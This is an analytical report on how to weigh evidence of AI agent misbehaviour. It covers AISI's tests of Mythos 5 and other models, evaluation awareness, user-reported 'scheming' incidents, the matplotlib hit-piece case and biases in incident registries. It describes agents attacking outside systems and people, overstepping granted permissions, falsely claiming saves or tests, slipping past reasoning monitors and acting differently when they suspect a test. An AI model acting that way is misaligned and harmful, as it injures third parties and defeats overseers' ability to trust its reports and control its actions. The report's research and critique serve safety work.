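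The nine runs that went out of scope, out of 43, were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. If, for example, four of the nine runs went out of scope only because of this material, Mythos 5 would have started the behaviour by itself in five runs, or 12% of the 43. AISI's public summary does not give the actual number.

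A cleaner estimate would report results separately for runs with and without access to other agents' leftovers, and for correct and faulty prompts. The best check would be to repeat the test with each agent in its own copy of the internet, so that none could find another's messages. However, that test would not show whether a failure can spread from one agent to the next, which a company with hundreds of agents on a shared network might need to know.

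The comparison between models is also weak. The five models other than Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had only 44 runs in total, an average of about nine each. None of those runs went out of scope, but a model that does so 10% of the time could easily stay in scope for nine runs.

### Two readings of the incident

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute sees an old machine-learning problem, in which systems find shortcuts that achieve the stated goal but not the intended one. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American for *AI agents went rogue again*. She thinks talk of "going rogue" obscures the decisions of the people who gave the agents their tools and access. Schneier similarly concluded from the published prompt that the models had found loopholes in the rules, not broken them.

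Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the scheming research organisation Apollo Research, puts more weight on the agents' repeated choice of unauthorised routes. Similar behaviour has appeared in models from several developers, although these developers all have strong commercial reasons to prevent it. Hobbhahn thinks this suggests that the problem is hard to fix, but says the science is too immature to tell whether it is inevitable.

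If the hacking task and the permissive setup were mainly responsible for the behaviour, it should largely disappear when the rules are clear or the work does not involve hacking, but it should persist if agents have a more general tendency to take unauthorised routes. The incidents at OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic cannot show which explanation is right, because they also arose in cybersecurity tests.

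AISI has since tested the effect of clearer information. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the run from just before the agent submitted its malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full history with a summary, and the researchers edited this summary before letting Mythos 5 continue. Another AI system simulated the results of Mythos 5's actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

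The edits added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 edits. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it kept attacking in only 3 of 25 runs.

A direct prohibition therefore worked far better than giving the model facts from which it could have inferred one. This partly supports Mitchell and Schneier, since the original agents had no such prohibition. But a loophole in the wording alone would not explain why the model ignored the prohibition in three runs, or why it attacked people it could identify as real.

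Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model engages in "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that let it finish the task. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred from a settings file for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers found clearly invalid arguments only for the view that the maintainer was simulated. The evidence comes largely from the model's written reasoning and answers, which may not reflect what caused its actions.

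The researchers also built 100 new simulated scenarios, again with hacking tasks. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Four other models did so in 1% of runs or fewer. The incident was therefore not just the result of one faulty prompt. But the 60% can't be compared with the 21% from the real incident, because every simulated run began with a summary of failed attempts and the researchers counted a different outcome.

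Obstacles in the simulation may also have lowered some rates. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, their main stated reason was practical difficulty, such as being unable to create an account. The newer Anthropic models more often reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's rate of 0% is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than the same rate from Claude Opus 5.5.

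### Test awareness

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave worse or better than usual. It may do things it would avoid in reality if it believes its surroundings are simulated, or behave unusually well if it believes someone is examining its conduct.

The first problem affects GPT-6 Astra's 32% rate. AISI had already found, in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), that the model took such actions more often than earlier OpenAI models. In the later experiment, however, the model said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its attacks still broke the rules of the task, but it might attack less often on the real internet.

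The second problem is that the newer Claude models (Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5), which attacked far less often than Mythos 5, were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they cannot confidently credit the improvement to better alignment. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of runs, though it identified the purpose in 45% when asked afterwards.

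Models are now good at recognising tests when someone asks them to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each commercial family, the newest model did best.

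Such scores depend on the questions researchers ask. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen for one model could understate another's ability by up to 0.08. Differences in which model wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings. A high score also does not show that a model uses this ability during a test.

Models can easily recognise many conventional tests. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 classified its own transcripts. For every kind of traditional test, it labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% for real ChatGPT conversations. Many of the test transcripts were recognisable from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

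If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is weak evidence that it doesn't suspect a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of a model's internal activity that were consistent with test recognition in about 26% of problems from a widely used coding test, compared with under 1% of real Claude conversations. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises experiments in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. In related experiments that altered the model's internal activity, the size and direction of the effect varied from model to model, so there is no standard way to correct for it.

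The easiest check is to compare how often a model says it is being tested during safety tests and during real use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer doing this. The rates in safety tests were similar to those in ordinary traffic, except in jailbreak tests, where the model sometimes remarked on the user's attempt. This comparison can expose a contrived test, but it misses cases where the model recognizes a test without saying so.

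When researchers cannot stop a model from suspecting that it is being tested, they can narrow the claim they make. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes an audit that produces a restricted claim instead of a general score. For Opus 5.5, a fair claim would be that it delivered no attacks in AISI's simulations, which it often suspected were alignment tests. Mythos 5 voiced suspicion too rarely for it to explain most of the attacks.

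### Whether tests have predicted behaviour after release

The most direct way to check whether laboratory results carry over to ordinary use is to forecast how often a model will misbehave and then count how often it does after release. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI did this for models in the GPT-5 series. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies and, after release, in real conversations.

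When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, this method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's standard test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before, was correct 54% of the time on the same categories, barely better than chance. The standard test is still useful for finding failures.

The predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so even a crude forecast can get their order roughly right. For GPT-5.4, the new method did no better on average across the 20 categories than simply assuming that every rate would stay the same.

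The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, including the tools, rather than from changes in what users asked.

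The forecasts covered ChatGPT conversations and left out coding agents, which is a serious limitation because agents' behaviour depends so heavily on tools. In a separate experiment with coding agents inside OpenAI, the researchers improved the simulated tools until an AI judge could no longer tell simulated endings from real ones. The judge picked the simulated ending as real 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6%. This makes the simulation more believable, but it does not show that forecasts based on it come true.

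Simulations of ordinary use are still unlikely to reveal very rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Researchers who want to study such a failure before it happens have to provoke it, and they cannot learn from that test how often it occurs in ordinary use.

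## User reports, screenshots and transcripts

Users see agents doing real work, which laboratory tests can only imitate, but they rarely keep records as complete as a laboratory's. A typical report is a post on X with a brief complaint and a screenshot of the agent admitting what it did. Grading such a report means finding out how much of it someone else could check.

### Checking a single report

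*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected hundreds of these posts for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London research organisation. In one, a Gemini agent reportedly edited a settings file in a software project to give itself permission to change files it could previously only read.

Checking a report starts with the person who posted it. A developer who uses their own name and identifies the project can answer questions and has a reputation to lose. Most posters have no public track record, so they would get an F (reliability cannot be judged) under the Admiralty Code. The next step is to check what evidence the poster has kept.

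| Material | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | The user made the claim | Whether any of it happened |
| Screenshot | An exchange like this may have appeared on a screen | Whether someone edited the image, and what came before and after |
| Share link to a chat | The chat service holds this conversation | Stored instructions, and anything the agent did outside the chat |
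| Full log | The instructions, tool calls and results, in order | Whether the user altered or shortened it |
| File history | What changed, when, and under which account | Whether the agent or a person was using the account |
| Confirmation by someone else | The effect was real | Why it happened |

Screenshots are weak evidence because anyone can change the text of a web page in their own browser before capturing it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that share links "cannot be doctored or faked", which is a fair description of the words in the conversation if the link leads to the developer's own site. But the user may have asked the model to play a role, or stored instructions that the link does not show. Share links are a chatbot feature, so people who use coding agents often have only screenshots.

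For the Gemini report, the project's version history would be better evidence than either. It would show the edit, the time and the account, all of which a colleague with access could confirm. It would not show what the agent's operator, the person who set it up and runs it, had told it to do. The edit would be much less alarming if the operator had written "fix whatever is blocking you" than if the operator had told the agent to leave the settings alone.

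Only someone who saw the effect directly can confirm a report. In one study, a single story about an agent that deleted a user's emails produced 112 posts. Those posts all concern one person's experience, so they are not 112 separate eyewitness accounts.

### Why a confession is weak evidence of motive

Many of the posts quote the agent's explanation for its behaviour. One agent said it had faked a repair "so you'd stop being angry". Another said it had invented trading results "to sound authoritative". A third had recommended a design that kept it at the centre of a system, and blamed "control bias" when the user confronted it.

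A model may make up its account of the past only when someone asks for it, as in the game with the secret number. The user's accusation can shape that account, because the model generates its reply from the whole conversation. Ezell and colleagues point out that training can also make the answer less reliable, because users tend to reward agreeable replies. A user who asks "Did you lie to me?" may get a yes whether or not the model lied. An investigator can check for this by restarting the conversation from the same point several times and asking neutral questions, or questions that suggest an innocent explanation. If the model agrees with every suggestion, its confession is not evidence of motive.

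Investigators can still use a confession as a lead. If an agent writes that it never ran a test, they can check the command history for the test. Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is somewhat better evidence, since the user's accusation can't have influenced it. But Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, and Shaffer Shane and colleagues advise extra caution about incidents that rely on it as evidence.

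### How the study arrived at 698 incidents

Shaffer Shane and colleagues looked for scheming but also counted "scheming-related" incidents. In these, the agent may have been misaligned without hiding anything, or hidden something without being misaligned. Their search covered 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026.

| Step | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Collect posts on X that mention AI, contain a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and include an image or chat link | 3,391,950 |
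| Screen them with a cheap language model, which has orders to keep doubtful cases | 183,420 |
| Score the text and images with Claude Opus 4.6, and keep posts with at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Remove experiments and merge posts about the same event | 698 |

The 183,420 "transcripts" counted in the study's abstract are only posts that passed a deliberately loose screen. Fewer than 0.5% of them scored 5.

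The researchers' software merged duplicates by grouping posts with similar wording, then joining groups that involved the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days. A final review of the larger groups corrected some mistakes and probably introduced others. It split five posts about Replit into five incidents, although one was a round-up and two were later reports of events already on the list. Errors like these could raise or lower the total, but the scores matter much more.

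### What a score of 5 means

The scale runs from 0 to 9 and is supposed to measure the overall strength and credibility of the evidence. The definitions below are condensed.

| Score | Meaning | Unique incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Irrelevant, a joke or an advertisement | not counted |
| 1 | An ordinary error, or misuse by the user | not counted |
| 2 | A claim with no supporting evidence | not counted |
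| 3 | Some evidence, but an innocent explanation is at least as plausible | not counted |
| 4 | Unusual behaviour, but the evidence is incomplete or an innocent explanation remains plausible | not counted |
| 5 | Clear evidence, and an innocent explanation is less plausible; but the evidence is partial, the behaviour is minor, or there are doubts about credibility | 516 |
| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
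| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of significant misalignment or notable concealment | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

About 74% of the incidents scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counts. If a stricter judge had marked each incident one point lower, only 182 would remain.

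The scale also combines credibility with severity, so a reader cannot tell whether a 5 means excellent evidence that an agent made one small unauthorised edit or patchy evidence that it carried out a long deception. Even with a complete log, the small edit could not score above 6. The researchers scored harm separately, but severity still affects the main score.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of 44 cases, scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Scoring these separately shows that 25 cases involved some of both, and that only five involved steps that could have fooled a user on closer review. But both scores measure only how serious the behaviour was. METR notes that many public accounts contain too little information to grade easily, and a third score for the strength of the evidence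 would show readers which ones.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked their scoring on 52 posts. Two experts scored each post, and nine language models then scored the same posts three times. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa between the two experts was 0.70. Of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the experts' consensus score, with a kappa of 0.77.

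The 0.77 does not show that the model judges better than a human expert. The consensus was usually the average of two people's scores, which is less erratic than either person's alone and so easier to match. The researchers also chose the model for its performance on these same 52 posts, so it might do slightly worse on new ones.

Kappa also gives little weight to small disagreements. On a ten-level scale, a disagreement of d points has a weight of (d/9)², so a one-point disagreement counts only 1/81 as much as a nine-point one. But the cutoff for an incident falls between 4 and 5, so a one-point disagreement there changes whether a post is counted as one.

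False alarms are another concern because so few posts qualify. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to one in every 400 of the 183,420 posts, it would produce about 460 false alarms, roughly half of the 895. A test on 52 posts cannot detect such a low error rate. Even if all 52 had been irrelevant and the model had rejected every one, by the rule of three, its error rate could still be almost 6%.

The model also cannot verify that a report is authentic. It assesses whether a screenshot is plausible and checks for signs of jokes or promotion, but a careful fake could pass. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that some reports may be inauthentic. They researched the background of some cases and suggest contacting the people who posted the reports when more certainty is needed.

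### What could explain the fivefold rise

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first month and 319 in the last, 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screen grew by a factor of 1.7, and negative posts about AI in general grew by a factor of 1.3. Neither chance nor general growth in complaints about AI can plausibly explain the difference, which leaves at least three other explanations.

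- Behaviour: newer agents may misbehave more often in the same amount of work.
- Adoption: people may be using more agents, or giving them longer tasks. If agent use rose fivefold and the failure rate stayed the same, incidents would also rise about fivefold, while complaints about chatbots might hardly change. OpenClaw, the free agent software involved in several of the best-known cases, came out in November 2025, a month into the study.
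- Reporting: once a few stories had spread, users may have become more likely to save screenshots and post them with the details that earn a high score.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge all three explanations. They say their method cannot reliably track changes in the propensity to scheme, because nobody outside the developers knows how many interactions could have led to scheming. They argue that the data can still suggest hypotheses and reveal sudden spikes, and compare it to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, in which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. A developer could better separate the explanations by publishing the number of failures per thousand agent sessions for one model version, using the same detection method each month.

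The project later became the Loss of Control Observatory, which recorded more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). June's total must therefore have been far below the 319 of February and March. The study had estimated growth of about 47% a month, so either that growth had stopped or the observatory had changed how it counts.

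The journalist Satyen K. Bordoloi criticises the study for relying on posts that users chose to share and for using a word that implies intent. He argues that misunderstood instructions or overly broad permissions could account for the incidents. These objections are reasonable, and the researchers raise versions of most of them. But Bordoloi divides the number of incidents by the number of posts screened, gets 0.39%, and concludes that AI does not scheme the other 99.61% of the time. The screened posts are complaints and comments, not a sample of AI use, so the percentage does not measure how often agents scheme. He suggests sampling the ordinary chats of about 100 users instead. That sample would provide a proper denominator but would probably be too small to find a rare failure.

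Summaries of the study have left out some of its caution. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, describes "nearly 700 real-world cases" but omits that three-quarters of them only just met the threshold.

### The matplotlib incident

The only incident to score 8 began in February 2026 with a rejected code change to Matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. An account called crabby-rathbun, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had proposed a small change to make the library faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the project requires human involvement in new code and had set the task aside for beginners. The account then published a blog post of about 1,100 words that named Shambaugh and accused him of prejudice and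 "gatekeeping".

All of this happened in public, and Willison described it the same week. He thought the code was clearly AI-generated and that the account appeared to be running on OpenClaw. It is harder to establish whether a person told the agent to attack Shambaugh.

There were good reasons to ask whether Rathbun was really an AI agent. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls Rathbun an "alleged AI agent" and notes that people had passed off their own activity as AI behaviour on Moltbook, a social network for agents. The withdrawn Ars Technica article also shows why readers should check the original posts. It attributed statements to Shambaugh that he had never made, and the outlet admitted that AI had generated them.

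In his blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gathered evidence about who was responsible. Using a method a reader sent him, he reconstructed the account's activity on GitHub, the site that hosts matplotlib's code. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that period. This is strong evidence that software was running the account. But GitHub's records do not include private messages to the agent, so its owner could have ordered the attack in a one-line message.

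The owner came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. They said they had set up the agent as a social experiment and mostly sent it short messages such as "respond how you want". They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported complaints about the post, they told it to "act more professional".

The owner also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It included the phrases "scientific programming God", describing the agent, and "Don't stand down", but no instruction to attack anyone. The agent had published almost the same text, without the last few lines. That match adds little evidence that the file is authentic, because the owner controlled the agent and could have supplied both copies.

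The agent's own account was even less useful. In one comment, it wrote that its operator had told it after the attack to stop arguing with maintainers. But it also seemed to say that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance. Shambaugh thought the comment was confused and put little weight on it.

Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the owner directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. The agent's speed, factual errors and later apology support the first explanation. But the owner is anonymous, could have messaged the agent at any time, and may have made up the personality file. The estimates are Shambaugh's own judgment, and he was the target of the attack, though he also sets out the evidence against his preferred explanation.

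Even if the agent acted without direction, it is unclear who made it so combative. OpenClaw agents can edit their own personality files, and the owner said they did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared in this agent's file. Dated versions of the file would help settle this, and the owner's messages would show whether anyone ordered the attack, but neither is public. The owner had also switched between models from several companies, so no single company had a full record.

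The score of 8 is hard to interpret. The agent attacked Shambaugh openly, so the case lacks the concealment that scheming requires. Shaffer Shane and colleagues relied on the personality file to conclude that the agent went against its owner's intentions, but the owner supplied that file and had also told the agent to respond as it liked. The account almost certainly published a personal attack after the rejection. It probably did so without human direction, but this is unconfirmed.

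### Telling deception from malfunction

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors include the model's training, its standing instructions and the software that connects it to its tools. Contextual factors include unclear tasks, faulty tools and misleading information. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. The term does not assume that the agent has a human-like mind. Investigators should consider all three groups before they conclude that an agent meant to deceive.

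One post on X describes a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 that told a user it had saved some material to disk, and confirmed this when the user asked twice. The agent had kept the material only in its working memory, and lost it when the software condensed that memory. The table lists four things that a full log might show.

| Finding in the log | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|
| The save failed, but the connecting software reported success | A software fault, which the agent passed on |
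| The agent treated adding text to its working memory as saving it | A misunderstanding of how its tools work |
| The agent said it had checked the disk but never ran a check | A false account of its own actions, for unknown reasons |
| The agent received an error message and then reported success | A misleading report, with stronger grounds to suspect deception |

Even the last finding would not establish a motive. To establish one, investigators would need reruns like those described earlier, such as one in which they tell the agent that a failed save would not harm the user.

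Severe harm is not evidence of deception. A user asked Google's coding tool Antigravity to clear a cache, and it deleted everything on a drive, including years of photographs. A command aimed at the wrong folder explains this without any hidden goal. Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that a model's poor understanding may better explain several of their most harmful cases, and they told their scoring model to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. They expect poor understanding to become a less plausible explanation as models improve, but even a very capable model can receive a false success message from a broken tool.

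### Records an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues list the records that would help investigators find the cause of an incident. The most useful ones answer these questions.

| Record | Question |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions and the user's messages | Did someone ask for this behaviour? |
| Web pages, emails and tool results that the agent read | Did an attacker or a faulty tool mislead it? |
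| Logs from the connecting software | Did the model receive the error messages? |
| The model's reasoning, replies and tool calls, with times | What did the agent do, and in what order? |
| Exact model version, settings and recent changes | Can investigators recreate the session, and did an update cause the failure? |
| The tools' permissions and their state before and after | What could the agent do, and what changed? |

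The developer often holds records that the user does not, and may delete them quickly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing. A user who suspects a serious failure should save the whole session and the affected files at once, and ask the developer to keep its logs.

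The cause of a failure can remain unknown even when everyone accepts that the failure was real. Microsoft confirmed and fixed EchoLeak, an email attack on its Copilot assistant, but the public notices left out the logs and the model's reasoning. Ezell and colleagues therefore could not determine whether Copilot had mistaken the attacker's hidden commands for the user's request, or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

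## Which failures become public, and what incident counts can show

An incident usually reaches a public catalogue in five steps. Someone notices that something went wrong, works out that an AI agent was responsible, and discloses it. A journalist or researcher then covers the story, and a cataloguer finds the account and decides it is good enough to record. Many events drop out before the last step, and some kinds drop out far more often than others. The resulting distortion is called reporting bias.

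The invented figures below follow two kinds of failure through these steps. The percentages are the share that survives each step.

| Step | Deleted databases | False claims to have run a test |
|---|---|---|
| Happened | 100 | 10,000 |
| Noticed | 90 (90%) | 500 (5%) |
| Traced to the agent | 72 (80%) | 100 (20%) |
| Disclosed | about 14 (20%) | 2 (2%) |
| Covered and catalogued | about 7 (50%) | 0 or 1 (20%) |

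A reader of this catalogue would conclude that agents often delete databases and rarely lie about tests, although the lies were 100 times as common as the deletions.

### What gets lost on the way

People notice failures with visible effects, such as a missing database, but a break-in can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations during hacking exercises, the earliest in April. Neither Anthropic nor its testing partner Irregular had known that the test machines were connected to the internet. Anthropic reached two of the organizations, and neither had detected the activity.

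Automated monitoring can also miss incidents. Anthropic later tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They would have missed the incident that worried the company most, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to treat the model's surroundings as simulated.

The first explanation of an incident is often wrong. In July, Anthropic described the three incidents as closer to operational failures than to misaligned behaviour, because the models had apparently believed that everything they attacked was part of the exercise. In September, after rerunning parts of the sessions with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written. Someone compiling a list of incidents from the July account could reasonably have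 recorded all three as configuration errors.

Disclosure depends heavily on who holds the information and what they stand to gain.

- Developers risk looking worse than their competitors if they are the only ones to publish their failures. A developer may also judge an incident too minor to disclose, as Google at first did with the Gemini intrusions.
- Affected organizations may not want anyone to know that they were vulnerable. In Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company described some milder cases, several of them on US government websites, but left out the organizations' names, partly at their request. Outsiders therefore cannot ask the victims to confirm the account.
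- Security vendors gain from publicizing flaws and have little reason to announce that a product resisted their attacks.
- Researchers get more credit for an attack that works than for one that fails. Kumar and colleagues observe that successful defences seldom get reported, and in 390 of their registry's 487 records the sources do not reveal how the agent's safeguards performed.

News outlets favour stories with a famous company, an identifiable victim or a dramatic quotation from the agent. News coverage and competitors' announcements can also prompt further disclosures. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

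| Incident | Happened | Noticed | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter Hugging Face | July 2026 | 19 July | 21 July |
| Claude enters three organizations' systems | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January 2026 | August | 9 September |
| Gemini enters three organizations' systems | May 2026 | By late July | September |

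The events were spread over roughly six months, from January to July. A chart based on publication dates would show a sudden jump in incidents in the summer of 2026, because that was when companies began looking harder for them.

Cataloguers then choose where to search and what to count. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, mostly in English, and found 602 candidates. They merged 115 duplicates and set aside 52 leads because they could not retrieve a supporting page. Each remaining event or campaign counts as one record, so an attack with thousands of victims has the same weight as an attack with one.

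### The Agent Incident Registry's results

The table sorts the registry's 487 records by how each event came to light.

| How the event came to light | Records | With realized harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt seen in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |
| All | 487 | 184 (38%) |

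In a responsible disclosure, the finder usually tells the vendor about a flaw before publishing it, so that the vendor can fix it before anyone is harmed. These records therefore almost never involve harm. By contrast, reports of failures without an attacker are biased toward harmful cases, because an agent's mistake rarely becomes news unless it causes some loss or damage.

The overall figure of 38% mostly reflects the mix of these groups. If researchers disclosed another 100 flaws, one of which had caused harm, the share would fall to 32% even though no agent had become safer.

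Kumar and colleagues base their main results on 336 records in which a generative AI system itself took the action. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realized harm. The largest source, an independent research site called Embrace The Red, supplied 75 records, none with realized harm. Excluding that site raises the share with realized harm to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40% (67 of 166 records).

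The 24% and the 40% both describe a collection of published reports, and the 40% is no closer to the truth. The gap between them shows how much the result depends on a few prolific publishers. The usual 95% interval for the 24% runs from 20% to 29%, but it treats every record as independent. Grouping records by source widens the interval to between 15% and 38%. Even the wider interval does not account for events that never became public.

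### Autonomy and harm

The registry also appears to show that more autonomous agents do more harm, since 8% of records for assistants involve realized harm, compared with 54% for fully autonomous systems. The table uses the registry's own counts for the 336 records. "Field records" includes attacks seen in the wild and failures with no attacker, and the last column combines disclosures with research demonstrations.

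| Autonomy shown in the event | Harm in all records | Field records | Harm in field records | Harm in disclosures and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 (8%) | 7 (8%) | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Needs approval for important actions | 2 of 25 (8%) | 2 (8%) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 (24%) | 52 (31%) | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 (54%) | 33 (56%) | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

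At every level of autonomy, field records usually involve harm, while disclosures and demonstrations almost never do. The overall share of records involving harm rises with autonomy mainly because field records make up 8% of the assistant records and 56% of the fully autonomous ones. Researchers have published many flaws in assistants, whereas fully autonomous systems are more often added to the registry after something has gone wrong.

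Kumar and colleagues made a similar adjustment in the full catalogue, recalculating each group's share as if all four had the same mix of disclosure routes. The adjusted shares were 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%, with no steady rise. The adjustment is rough because some groups contain only one or two field records, and it does not show that autonomy is harmless. An agent that acts without approval has more chances to do damage. An experiment could measure that by giving the same agent the same tasks with and without approval steps, but the registry has no such matched cases.

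### The registry's conflict of interest

Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, and they declare this as a conflict of interest relevant to how they collected and coded the records. The company benefits from a longer list of failures. The data and code accompany the paper, so the arithmetic is easy to check, but the judgments behind the labels are harder to verify. One curator made or settled the initial labels, and a second person could see them while reviewing, so there is no measure of how often two people would agree independently.

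Kumar and colleagues marked 113 records as debatable on whether the agent itself acted. Among all records in which an agent acted, including those without generative AI, 33% involved harm. That share could range from 27% to 42%, depending on how the debatable cases are labeled.

The paper's main conclusions are that the registry cannot support rankings of vendors, estimates of deployment risk or claims about how well defences work. These conclusions do not favour its writers' employer, which is a modest reason to trust them. Sales material that used the 487 records to show that agents are dangerous would contradict the paper.

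### Why counts cannot give rates

The number of incidents in a catalogue depends on three quantities:

recorded incidents = opportunities × failure rate × share of failures that get recorded

Comparing agents' failure rates from incident counts requires knowing how much each agent was used and what share of its failures was recorded. Suppose a catalogue lists 40 failures of agent A over 10 million sessions and ten of agent B over 1 million. The recorded rates are four per million sessions for A and ten for B. If one in five of A's failures was recorded but only one in ten of B's, the true rates are 20 and 100 per million, so A fails one-fifth as often as B despite having four times as many recorded failures.

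NASA's long-running Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, and merges multiple reports of the same event. Kumar and colleagues cite its warning that the reports cannot be used to estimate how often events happen in total or to establish a stable trend. Aviation authorities have good records of the number of flights, but dividing reports by flights would not give the rate of dangerous events, because nobody knows what share of those events people report. For the same reason, publishing the number of agent sessions would only partly help readers estimate the rate of agent incidents.

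Voluntary reports are still useful for identifying hazards. One well-documented account of an agent deleting files with no attacker involved is enough to justify testing for that failure. Kumar and colleagues use their registry to find kinds of failure that existing tests leave out.

The overlap between sources is not a reliable guide to how many incidents are missing, because the sources are not independent. Ecologists use overlap to estimate fish populations. They mark and release some fish, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If two independent sources listed 50 and 40 incidents, with 20 in common, the estimated total would be 50 × 40 ÷ 20, or 100. But incident sources copy from one another and favour the same famous cases, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Kumar and colleagues therefore reject using their 115 duplicates to infer how many events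 remain hidden.

### METR's catalogue of 44 incidents

METR's catalogue covers cases where agents clearly acted against a user's intention, but excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. The table shows where the 44 cases came from.

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| Recent Anthropic system cards, the reports published with new models | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
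| Companies that shared cases anonymously | 2 |

Of the 24 publicly reported incidents, 21 involve Anthropic's models. This is good evidence that Anthropic publishes detailed accounts, but almost no evidence that its models misbehave more than others. METR also selected the 18 cases from its own tests. It had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and included only those that seemed most interesting in a quick review.

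METR reports that none of the 44 agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But an agent that succeeded in erasing the evidence would probably not be in the catalogue. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or report.

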